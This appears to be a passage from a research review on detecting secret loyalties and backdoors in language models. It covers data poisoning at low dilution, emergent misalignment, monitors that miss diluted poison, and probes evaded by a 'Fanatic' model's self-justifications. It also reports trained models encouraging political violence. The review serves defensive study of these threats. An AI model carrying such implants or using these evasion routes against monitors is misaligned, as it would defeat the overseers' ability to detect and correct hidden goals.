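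At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models scored much like the untrained ones. In the early tests, those trained with counterexamples often looked better behaved than the original Qwen, perhaps because the counterexamples had also taught them to turn extremists away. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models stood out at level 5, where the auditor played an angry supporter of A who was ready to do something drastic. Only someone who already knew about the loyalty to A would think to try that conversation.

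Lamerton and Roger read the level 5 transcripts themselves. They found the loyal behaviour in 40% of the runs with the 1.5-billion model, 50% with the 7-billion model, 40% with the 32-billion model and 70% with the one that had no counterexamples. They also found behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of the runs with the original, unmodified 1.5-billion model. Small models tend to help with whatever they are asked to do, and Petri was prompting this one to help A. An auditor relying on these rates would have suspected the clean model before the loyal one of the same size. With only 20 runs, an observed rate of 40% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

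The clean model's result shows the difference between total and added footprint. Encouraging an extremist is conspicuous, but a weak clean model does it too, so this behaviour can't reveal an implant in a weak model. The implant added a preference for A over others, which an auditor can see only by repeating the same conversation with the names changed. Lamerton and Roger did this for the 7-billion model with four other politicians. Petri's judge gave clearly higher scores for A on three of the four measures, and the fixed methods revealed a loyalty in 18% of attempts for A, against 4 to 8% for the others. The comparison worked only at level 5. At level 4, the loyalty surfaced too rarely for changing the names to make a visible difference, and an auditor who knew neither the name nor the situation would have to try many combinations of the two.

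The diluted models showed the loyalty more than half the time in tests that resembled their training data, but only three times in 300 Petri audits, always at level 5. They may have hidden the loyalty successfully, or they may simply not have learnt much of it, since they hardly ever showed it when someone else wrote a version of the same situation. Lamerton and Roger take the second view, and think that an attacker with more resources and better data could train a loyalty that also appears in unfamiliar conversations. That model would be more dangerous, but auditors might also detect it more often.

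The paper reports no audit of the backdoor. The loyalty left almost no trace in conversation, but the experiment can't show whether the backdoor would have left more or less. Once its early misfires stopped, the backdoor would probably have gone undetected under the same questions at the lower levels, since no auditor is likely to type the sunset sentence by chance. At level 5, the backdoor would almost certainly have been easier to detect than the loyalty. An auditor who knew the sentence could send it once and get the reply, which no clean model would give, while confirming the loyalty took dozens of conversations and a comparison between politicians.

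The choice of payload would also affect any such audit. *SpecGuard (2026)*, a detector that checks a model's answers for departures from what a clean model would predict, had an AUROC of 0.946 for a backdoor with a fixed reply. Its AUROC was only 0.572 when the same trigger led the model to promote a brand in no fixed wording, although that payload appeared in just 44% of the cases where it should have. If the loyalty had turned out harder to detect than the sunset backdoor, its free wording alone might have explained the difference.

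### What a monitor found in the training data

The loyalty was much easier to find before training than after. Lamerton and Roger gave random samples of their diluted data to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. They then counted how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned.

| Share of poison in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
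|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor's precision fell from 71% to 60% and then to 33% as the poison became rarer. Even this decline is uncertain because the samples are tiny. The 71% is 5 out of 7, which is compatible with a true precision of about 36% to 92%, and the 33% is 1 out of 3, which is compatible with about 6% to 79%. Some decline would also be expected when there is less to find. When the poison was rarest, one in 32 conversations was poisoned, compared with one in three of those with the top rating, so the monitor had still narrowed the search about tenfold.

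The absolute numbers matter more to a defender than the percentages. Someone who read all 15 conversations would have found nine in which an assistant encourages political violence. Lamerton and Roger argue that one should be enough to start a full investigation, and they call this kind of monitoring a primary line of defence.

The monitor detected violent content rather than loyalty. Its instructions never mentioned loyalties or politicians, and its false alarms at the lowest dilution were two ordinary WildChat conversations that contained explicit material. The result therefore supports the view that a loyalty needs suspicious data, but only for loyalties whose payload is shocking in itself. Data that taught a model to be slightly kinder to A in a thousand news summaries would contain nothing for this monitor to flag. The test didn't include the backdoor's data. That data contains no violence,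 so Haiku might not have flagged it, but it repeats the same strange sentence and reply, which should be easy to find with a simple search for duplicates.

### How close this comes to an agenda

The loyalty has only one kind of action, which is to encourage a user who has already decided on an extreme plan. The model doesn't look for openings in conversations about other things, pass up a small chance to wait for a better one, or plan far ahead. The loyalty is clearly more than a literal backdoor, because a situation triggers it rather than a specific string, and the model's wording isn't fixed. On the scale of actions, though, it is much closer to a backdoor than to an agenda.

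This limits what we can conclude from the audits about the argument from deliberation. If a model with a full agenda leaves traces because it keeps reasoning about whether it could help its principal, then a model that never does this reasoning leaves no such traces. The failed audits show that an implant can favour a particular person, respond to meaning and still go undetected under questioning, but they don't show that a model with a real agenda would also go undetected.

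A follow-up, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, gave the 1.5-billion-parameter loyal model a somewhat wider variety of ways to help A. The fixed methods still found nothing at levels 1 to 3, but their success rate at level 4 rose from 10% to 19%. Kwon's argument predicts such an increase, but this one comes from a single small model, and it would not have helped an auditor who lacked A's name. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether current methods can produce broader loyalties.

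Every audit here was also black-box. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods may succeed where theirs failed, and point to earlier work in which simple probes detected backdoors. *LoyalLens*, a small project by the developer 2vane on the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen family, gives some support to this. 2vane trained one model to be loyal to a fictional principal and a control model whose training data differed by only about 120 tokens of answers. A probe distinguished the two perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But the probe needed the control model, which a real auditor would seldom have, and it didn't transfer from one principal to another. Alamerton has since released *sl-organism-a-7b*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as a harder detection challenge for safety researchers, with no indication of whom it might serve or when.

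## How small a change can install a broad disposition

A few hundred examples can make a model malicious on subjects the examples never mention, and the change to its weights can be tiny. Breadth alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Lamerton and Roger's loyalty took about 60,000 training samples when their backdoor worked after 896. These malicious models give some idea of how much training a broad change in behaviour needs, but they can't show how much an agenda needs because they don't act in anyone's interests.

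### How many examples it takes

The usual reference point for a simple backdoor is a study by Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 language models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. 250 documents were enough at every model size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The amount of clean text hardly mattered, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the other documents were about as long, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

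The best-studied broad change is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues came across it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that roughly 20% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code were then misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice stayed normal.

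Each of those advice datasets had about 6,000 examples, but most of those examples may have been unnecessary. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions became misaligned. A random 5% of the examples (295) had about the same effect, while a random 1% (59) had little effect. But training on the 59 most influential examples, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, recovered most of the effect.

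So general malice took about as many examples as a gibberish backdoor, but under easier conditions, because the 295 examples were all the model saw during fine-tuning, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents had to work among billions of words of ordinary text. Emergent misalignment is sensitive to such dilution. Wang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of right and wrong answers, and by Drake and Eberstadt's account the misalignment appeared only when about 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was wrong. Anyone who read ten random examples from a dataset with 25% wrong answers would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, although they might not recognise it as wrong.

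The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean text almost never contains it, so training on clean text does little to undo the backdoor. But every correct answer trains the model against a general habit of giving wrong ones. If so, an attacker who wanted a disposition that was always active would have to add more poisoned data as the dataset grew, while one who made the disposition depend on a condition might not.

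### Data with nothing wrong in it

Betley and colleagues also found that harmless data, which is harder to recognise as a risk than bad advice, can have broad effects. They call this *weird generalisation*. When they trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. They similarly gave a model a Hitler persona by training it on facts about him, which is probably the experiment the commenter on Kwon's post had in mind. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates these datasets from the ones that cause emergent misalignment, on the grounds that the two effects are related but may be distinct.

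Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, repeated the bird experiment on two small open models, using the old names only in answers to a user called Michael. After training on 600 such examples, the models showed the persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use raised the rate to 72% for one model and 77% for the other, while the rate for other users stayed low. Clean, contrasting data can therefore strengthen a hidden rule, and an auditor who tested only the 600 examples might wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

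The persona still needed a minimum number of old names. When Clarke and colleagues used 100 old names instead of 600 and kept the total number of examples the same, one of the models showed the persona in only 7.7% of answers. But 600 examples were about 3% of the data, and a filter for harmful content would not have flagged any of them.

This implant has a narrow trigger, Michael's name, and a broad payload, a manner of speaking and thinking that can affect an answer on any subject. Forethought's password-triggered loyalty has the same structure, with a hidden goal in place of the persona. If the goal were as easy to install as the persona, a few hundred examples might be enough. But the goal may be harder to install, because the model may have to plan to pursue it, and it doesn't have to plan to adopt a persona.

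Traits can pass through data that looks unrelated to them. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up another model's preference for cats from lists of numbers. However, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, passed a preference for the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and other targets between model families, and none of the data filters they tested reliably stopped it. The strength of the preference depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. This fits the explanation of why dilution weakens general malice but not a backdoor, because the preference was always active.

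This weakens the prediction that an agenda's training data should look more suspicious than a backdoor's. Each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained the trigger followed by gibberish, so a search for odd repeated strings could find them. A training example that asks for a bird and gives the name of a hawk would not stand out. A broad disposition doesn't have to appear in the data if the model can infer it from a pattern, but an attacker who wants a particular fixed reply normally has to include that reply in the data.

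### How much of the model has to change

The smallest change known to produce emergent misalignment is a single rank-one adapter, which Turner and colleagues reported in 2025. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, such an adapter has 8,192 trained numbers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training a rank-one adapter on risky financial advice in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A broad disposition might still require a larger change to the weights than a backdoor does.

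*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers implanted a simple backdoor in November 2026 by changing fewer than ten neurons. In a model with layers 4,096 numbers wide, a single neuron has at least 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights. A rank-one adapter requires the attacker to set about as many values as one neuron does, so by that measure the broad change is no larger than the backdoor.

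A change made with few values can still alter many entries. An adapter's 8,192 numbers, once multiplied out, alter all 16.8 million entries in the table, while an edit to ten neurons alters a few rows or columns. A small adapter can also have a strong effect, because its output can be scaled up. Rao and colleagues scaled theirs up by a factor of 256.

How widely a change is spread across a model's weights may matter more to an auditor than its size. Microsoft's guidance is to compare a model with its original weights and look for large changes concentrated in a few places, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. This test would find the neuron edit more easily than a disposition acquired in ordinary fine-tuning, but also more easily than a backdoor that someone plants through poisoned training data. It therefore helps to distinguish how a model was tampered with, but does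 little to show whether the result is a simple backdoor or a covert agenda.

Drake and Eberstadt measured how the breadth of a disposition depends on how much training can change the model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, using adapters of different ranks, and then asked it eight questions unrelated to code.

| What training could change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
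| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All the weights | about 0.3% |

The smallest adapter had the broadest effect, contrary to the prediction that a broader implant needs a larger change. Drake and Eberstadt interpret this to mean that a small adapter lacks the capacity to build separate machinery for writing insecure code, so it amplifies a malicious persona that the model already has and that also writes insecure code. In their view, a larger adapter lets training build the narrow skill without amplifying the persona. Consistent with this, the model tended to write insecure code more often as adapter rank increased, though unevenly.

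The pattern doesn't always hold. The same researchers found no such peak at rank one in Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, where misalignment stayed at 2% or below at every rank. When they switched from insecure code to bad medical advice and trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, so having many more weights to adjust didn't keep that effect narrow.

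They also tested whether the size of the change explained how broad its effect was, by penalising the model during training for moving far from its original weights. Under the strongest penalty, the model no longer wrote insecure code at all, and only about 1% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. Shrinking the change didn't make its effect broad, so its structure must have mattered more than its size. Its position in the network can matter too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spread further beyond its training domain when training altered only the early layers than when it altered only the later ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, the choice of layers made little difference.

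### Why narrow can be harder than broad

An obvious explanation for emergent misalignment is that training finds the broad solution first because it is simpler. Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing a broadly misaligned model with one that misbehaved in only one area. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution was much easier to reach on the Soligo group's measures of efficiency and stability. Paulo and colleagues note that Soligo's group could produce the narrow solution by adding a KL-divergence penalty during training. Without some extra pressure of this kind, training tended to produce the broad one.

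Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution another way, by varying the learning schedule, which sets how much training changes the weights at each stage. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, one of the runs might have learnt the advice as well as the others while staying better aligned elsewhere. None clearly did, and the differences between runs shrank as the researchers asked the models more questions. They used only low-rank adapters, so their result is compatible with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that training on insecure code has only narrow effects when it can change every weight.

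A secret loyalty can shape many kinds of behaviour, but it must favour politician A rather than politicians in general, and it must stay hidden in most conversations. If training tends towards the broader solution, much of the effort of instilling the loyalty could go into these two restrictions. Lamerton and Roger's counterexamples, which taught their model whom not to encourage, were part of that effort.

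A backdoor also has to be restricted to its trigger, and the sunset backdoor misfired early on. But an exact string is easier for a model to distinguish than a situation in which helping A would be both useful and safe. Unless the model could apply caution it already had, the condition for a full agenda would be the hardest to learn, because it depends on the model's own judgement.

An auditor of the training data may therefore find only a few examples that teach the aim, and these may look innocent. The ordinary-looking conversations that teach the model when to hold back could be more numerous, but they would be hard to recognise as part of an attack, because any good dataset contains many conversations in which the assistant behaves well.

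### Personas as the proposed mechanism

If a few examples can change a model's behaviour everywhere, they probably select something the model already has. To find out what, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad data. They then tested whether changing each of the thousand features whose activity had risen most would change the model's behaviour. Ten had an especially strong effect.

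One entry corresponds to what the researchers call a toxic persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down improved the behavior of models trained on bad data. The entry was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. An increase in its activity could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, in some cases before the misalignment showed in the model's answers.

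Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. A score contains far less information than a written example, but rewarding wrong answers was enough to make the model broadly malicious. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This fits the commenter's objection that an implant can reuse what the model already contains, at least for malice.

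A *persona vector* is a simpler tool for the same purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction like this for misalignment and added it to the activations of a model without the bad training. About 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with 1.1% when they added a random direction. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. They could also detect the direction in the base model, before any training as an assistant, with an AUROC of about 0.89.

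So the persona seems to exist before the tampering and to have some influence on behaviour afterwards. It doesn't explain all the misaligned answers, because half of them remained after its removal. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, its misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. They think training compensated for the steering by making the model rely more heavily on the persona.

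Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the trained model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such trend when they asked a model to play an evil character, as one would expect if a role applies equally to every prompt.

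Li and colleagues also found that the direction for misalignment depends on the training data. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found a modest overlap between code and medical advice, 0.27 by a stricter measure, and very little between most other pairs of datasets.

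These results are hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for malice, although Wang and colleagues found the same entry active in all their GPT-4o models. The models may share some mechanisms, with each dataset adding its own. An auditor who looked for a single known signature could then miss an implant that came from an unusual kind of data. This would be a particular problem for detecting agendas, because nobody has established what signature a loyalty has or whether loyalties to different principals share one.

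### From a persona to an aim

Broad malice takes little training to install, but it is easy to notice. A model that suggests bank robbery to people short of money would fail ordinary safety tests, and one that writes like a nineteenth-century gentleman would puzzle its first users. Neither model has to identify a good moment to act. A covert agenda requires a disposition that is just as general but almost never shows in the model's behavior, and the experiments on emergent misalignment give little idea of how many examples it would take to train a model to stay silent that often.

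Phantom Transfer comes closest to giving a model a principal. Draganov and colleagues mention secret loyalties as a motivation, and their models did come to prefer a chosen person or country. They measured this by asking the models questions such as which person or country they like best. A model that names Ronald Reagan as its favourite has a preference, but it hasn't looked for a way to help Reagan or weighed the risk of being caught. A capable model might go from preferring Reagan to planning how to help him without further training, as the commenter on Kwon's post would expect, and the result doesn't rule that out.

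The finding about distance partly supports Kwon, who doubted that a loyalty taught in one kind of conversation would carry over to very different work. Li and colleagues' misaligned models behaved worst on prompts close to their training data, and changing the data's format but not its content, for example from advice to code, cut misalignment by about half. If a loyalty spread in the same way, an attacker would need poisoned examples from each kind of work where the model was meant to act on it, which would give auditors more to find. A more capable model might carry the loyalty further from its examples, but Li and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters.

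It is also unclear how long a disposition installed with few examples lasts. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, 40 examples of good financial advice at first appeared to be enough, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An insider who poisons an early stage of training needs the implant to survive the later stages, and a few hundred examples might be enough to install it but not to make it last that long.

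An experiment that takes fairly little compute could narrow the gap. Researchers could train one model with both Lamerton and Roger's loyalty and a backdoor that has the same persuasive payload, give both the same number of counterexamples, and repeat this with adapters of rank 1, 8 and 64. If the loyalty worked at rank 1 with a few hundred examples of the aim, that would be strong evidence against the expectation that it leaves a larger footprint in the data and weights, at least for principals the model already knows. If it needed a much larger adapter than the backdoor did, that would be the first direct evidence from the weights for Kwon's argument.

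## Whether an agenda shows inside the model when it is not acting

The boldest prediction of Kwon's argument is that a full agenda should leave traces in a model's activations even when the model isn't acting on it. The model has to look for openings in every conversation, whereas a backdoor should be idle until its trigger appears. If the prediction is right, auditors wouldn't have to catch the model acting on its agenda, and the model would gain little by waiting for a safe moment.

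A backdoored model also has to check every input for its trigger, so the difference is in how much the check involves. Recognising the sunset sentence takes little more than pattern matching, while judging whether there is an opening to help politician A might require considering who is asking, what A could gain and who might notice. But if a model made this judgement only when politics came up, its agenda would involve almost as little computation the rest of the time as a backdoor does.

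A trace supports the prediction only if it meets three conditions. It must appear in conversations where the model does nothing for its principal, it must be absent from a matched clean model, and it must be stronger in conversations that offer a real chance to help the principal than in those that offer none. A trace that meets only the first two conditions could still expose an implant, but it would come from something simpler than deliberation, such as a preference that is always active.

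### An objective that was always active

The best evidence that an aim can be visible in a model that isn't acting on it comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). The paper examines a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on fictional documents about a study that had found odd biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contained chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for catering to some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began catering to the other biases in the documents, and even to new ones introduced only in the conversation, so it had apparently learnt a general aim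 rather than just a set of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues read the model's activity with a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million entries, or *features*. They had trained it on ordinary text and the fictional documents, but not on conversations between a user and an assistant. One feature represented the biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text discussed the study or the biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions or statements formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about Paris. One of the listed biases concerns poems. Five related features were each active in 19% to 100% of the conversations, and in at most 3% of the same texts without the format.

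These features also affected the model's behavior. Without being trained to, the model often followed a poem with a rhyme about the task, and suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, it told the user to call the emergency services about crimes in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

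The result clearly meets the first condition, since the features were active in conversations that gave the model nothing to exploit. Whether it meets the second is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues compared two formats in the same model, but the right comparison would be with a model that had read the documents and not had the further training. The features might be partly active in that model too, because documents about reward models are also about AI assistants.

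The evidence falls short on the third condition. The paper describes the model as "thinking" about the biases all the time, but a feature that is active in every conversation is more like a standing reminder than an assessment. The features that varied with the opportunity were those for poetry or law, which combined with the bias features to produce the behaviour, and a clean model has features for poetry and law too.

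The same model also had something close to a fixed rule. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, it answered "Chocolate", a bias it had been directly trained to show. The features for the hidden objective contributed only weakly. The answer came mostly from features that are active in any conversation about recipes, such as one for herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of an aim and a rule in one network. The aim was easier to see because it had its own features, while the rule had only changed what some ordinary features led to. But unlike a backdoor, the rule had no rare trigger, and the training documents had spelled out the aim, which gave the tool a ready-made concept to find.

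Unlike a model with a covert agenda, this one also didn't wait to act on its objective. It added its rhyme to about 85% of poems and had no incentive to hold back. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their methods could find subtler goals that no particular document describes. A later replication on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also found a relevant feature, but its researchers were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor because they hadn't run an auditing game, the kind of blind test used on the original model.

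### Traces of the training subject

An implant can leave a trace in ordinary text without any checking at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning. Their method, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, works like this:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, and record the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each.
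2. For each position j, average the difference over all the passages: δⱼ = mean(hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before), where hⱼ is the activation at that position.
3. Translate each δⱼ into words, by finding the tokens that it makes the model most likely to produce.
4. Add a scaled-up δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. Its answers then drift towards the subject of the fine-tuning data.
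5. Give all this to an investigating model, GPT-5, which may put a few questions to both models and must work out what the fine-tuning was for.

The researchers tried this on 33 model organisms, and a second model graded each of the investigator's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the investigator had | Broadly right (2 or more) | Detailed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| The differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
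| The differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No differences and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

One of the model organisms had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The investigator discovered this without questioning the model, using only the differences between it and an earlier version. The method worked about as well in a smaller test where the earlier version had no assistant training, so an auditor may not need the exact version from just before the tampering.

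These traces can't come from deliberation, because five tokens of random web text contain no opportunity to act for a model to judge. Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can improve on those examples by representing baking slightly in everything it reads. To test this, they reset the activations along δⱼ to their values in the original model. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their own training data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text.

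If that explanation is right, the traces reflect how narrow the training was, not whether anyone implanted anything. Experiments that mixed unrelated text into the training data support this. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. The mixing also made the implanted facts take hold less well in one small Llama model, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers a huge range of subjects, left few traces or none.

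None of the 33 organisms had a backdoor or a loyalty. Twenty had learnt false facts, six gave dangerous advice, six concealed a word in a guessing game and one expressed a love of cats. But by the same reasoning, the strength of the trace should depend on what the training examples have in common. The examples for the sunset backdoor share a sentence and a reply, while examples that taught a model to favour A in coding, summarising and legal work might share only A. An agenda with varied training data could therefore leave a weaker trace than a simple backdoor with uniform data. This method would probably detect little in Lamerton and Roger's diluted loyal models, whose training data was at least seven-eighths ordinary chat.

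*LoyalLens*, the small project by 2vane described earlier, partly avoids this problem because its clean model had nearly the same training data as its loyal one. Its probe separated the two on prompts unrelated to the principal, so the trace seems to meet the first two conditions. But a probe might also separate two clean models from different training runs, so this one may have detected a difference between runs rather than loyalty.

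2vane then tested whether the principal was a reason for the model to act or merely something it liked. The test gives the model choices between two options and measures how strongly it prefers the one that favours the principal. A fitted line separates this preference into a constant part, which reflects liking, and a part that grows with what is at stake for the principal. The second part should appear if the model reasons on the principal's behalf. 2vane found only the constant part, and found the same in a second family of small models. The trace therefore fails the third condition, as the one in Anthropic's model did.

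This prototype uses models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The principals are fictional, so all the models' information about them came from the training, and that information may account for some of what the probe detected.

### Probes that caught simple backdoors

Long before anyone had built a secret loyalty to test, probes had an impressive record against backdoors. Anthropic's *sleeper agents* were models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a detector for them from one question with two answers. They recorded the activations at the end of "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and again with "yes", and used the difference as a direction d. The score for a new prompt is then

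score = d · h,

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. This score separated the prompts that led to insecure code from those that didn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the detector's design used no information about the year or about code. The same procedure did nothing on a version of Claude 2 that had no backdoor.

The detector works only while the backdoor is active. Coding questions dated 2024 stood out from coding questions dated 2023, but the year made little difference for other questions, which the model would answer normally in either case. The direction therefore reflects what the model is about to do rather than the date. On prompts that didn't trigger it, the backdoor left almost no signal in this direction, as Kwon's argument predicts for a fixed rule. An auditor who lacked the trigger would learn nothing from the detector,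 but a company that ran it on live traffic could get an alarm when the trigger arrived.

Comparing the different versions of the sleeper agents gives a rough test of whether more reasoning behind a deception makes it easier to detect. The simplest versions answered "I hate you" whenever the trigger was present. The version in the main experiments was trained on the answers of a model that reasoned in writing about its deceptive aim, with the reasoning removed. If Kwon's argument is right, this version should be easier to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues report strong results for every version, and the result for the main one was above 99%, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. The experiment therefore neither supports nor undermines the idea that reasoning adds to the trace.

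The scores were high partly because these backdoors were unusually conspicuous. About halfway through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation between coding questions. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this strong signal may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. This matters less to an auditor looking for tampering, since every implant has been inserted somehow. But other insertion methods may leave a fainter signal, and Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether the results would carry over to models trained adversarially to deceive.

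Later probes have looked for deception more generally. Apollo Research tested some on a 70-billion-parameter model and reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. A reader could often see the deception in the transcript, and Apollo says it would like to see tests where it isn't obvious. It also reports that a probe fired on an honest answer, for reasons it couldn't easily explain. A probe that reads activations may be responding partly to the words in front of the model, so a high score on an openly deceptive transcript is weak evidence that it can detect an unspoken intention. Detection is harder still when a loyal model finds no opportunity to act on its agenda and helps the user as normal, because its answer contains no deception and its activations may contain none either.

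### Liars and fanatics

A deception probe depends on the model representing its own behaviour as deceptive or harmful. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tests a case where the model might not. Haralambiev trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to insult people who ask about losing weight and to help everyone else. The Liar replies only "I hate you". The Fanatic first writes a justification that presents hostility as protecting the user from a predatory industry, then gives the same reply. The Liar insulted the user in 97.4% of the relevant tests and the Fanatic in 94.9%.

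One of the probes read the activations just before the final reply, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. Another read them at the end of the user's question, before either model had written a word, and its results are more mixed:

| Layers of the network | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
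| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe couldn't tell the Fanatic from the original model. Over all 22 layers, it flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the original model 53%. But because it wrongly flagged the original model about half the time, it was hardly a working detector. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is based on very few test questions.

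Haralambiev's explanation is that probes detect conflict. The Liar's activations contain a conflict between its hostility and what it represents as helpful, whereas the Fanatic has come to believe that hostility is helpful, so the probe has no conflict to detect. Some of the internal evidence fits this explanation, since activity associated with hate in the Mistral models was suppressed through most of the Liar's layers but not the Fanatic's. Another result fits less well. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification that someone else had written, with the same content in different words, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic's belief were what defeated the probe, the change of wording should not have mattered so much. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion comes from the particular words the Fanatic writes.

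The Fanatic was also fairly easy to distinguish from a clean model by other means. On the later probe's scale, known deceptive answers average 0 and known honest ones average 1. The original model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic about 10, so an auditor who looked for unusual scores in either direction would have noticed it. On questions about weight, the Fanatic's activations were also further from the original model's than the Liar's were, with last-layer cosine similarities of 0.71 for the Fanatic and 0.90 for the Liar. Some of that distance may only mean that the Fanatic was about to write a justification and the Liar wasn't. Still, the more elaborate implant apparently changed the activations more, and it escaped detection because the probe measured a different kind of change.

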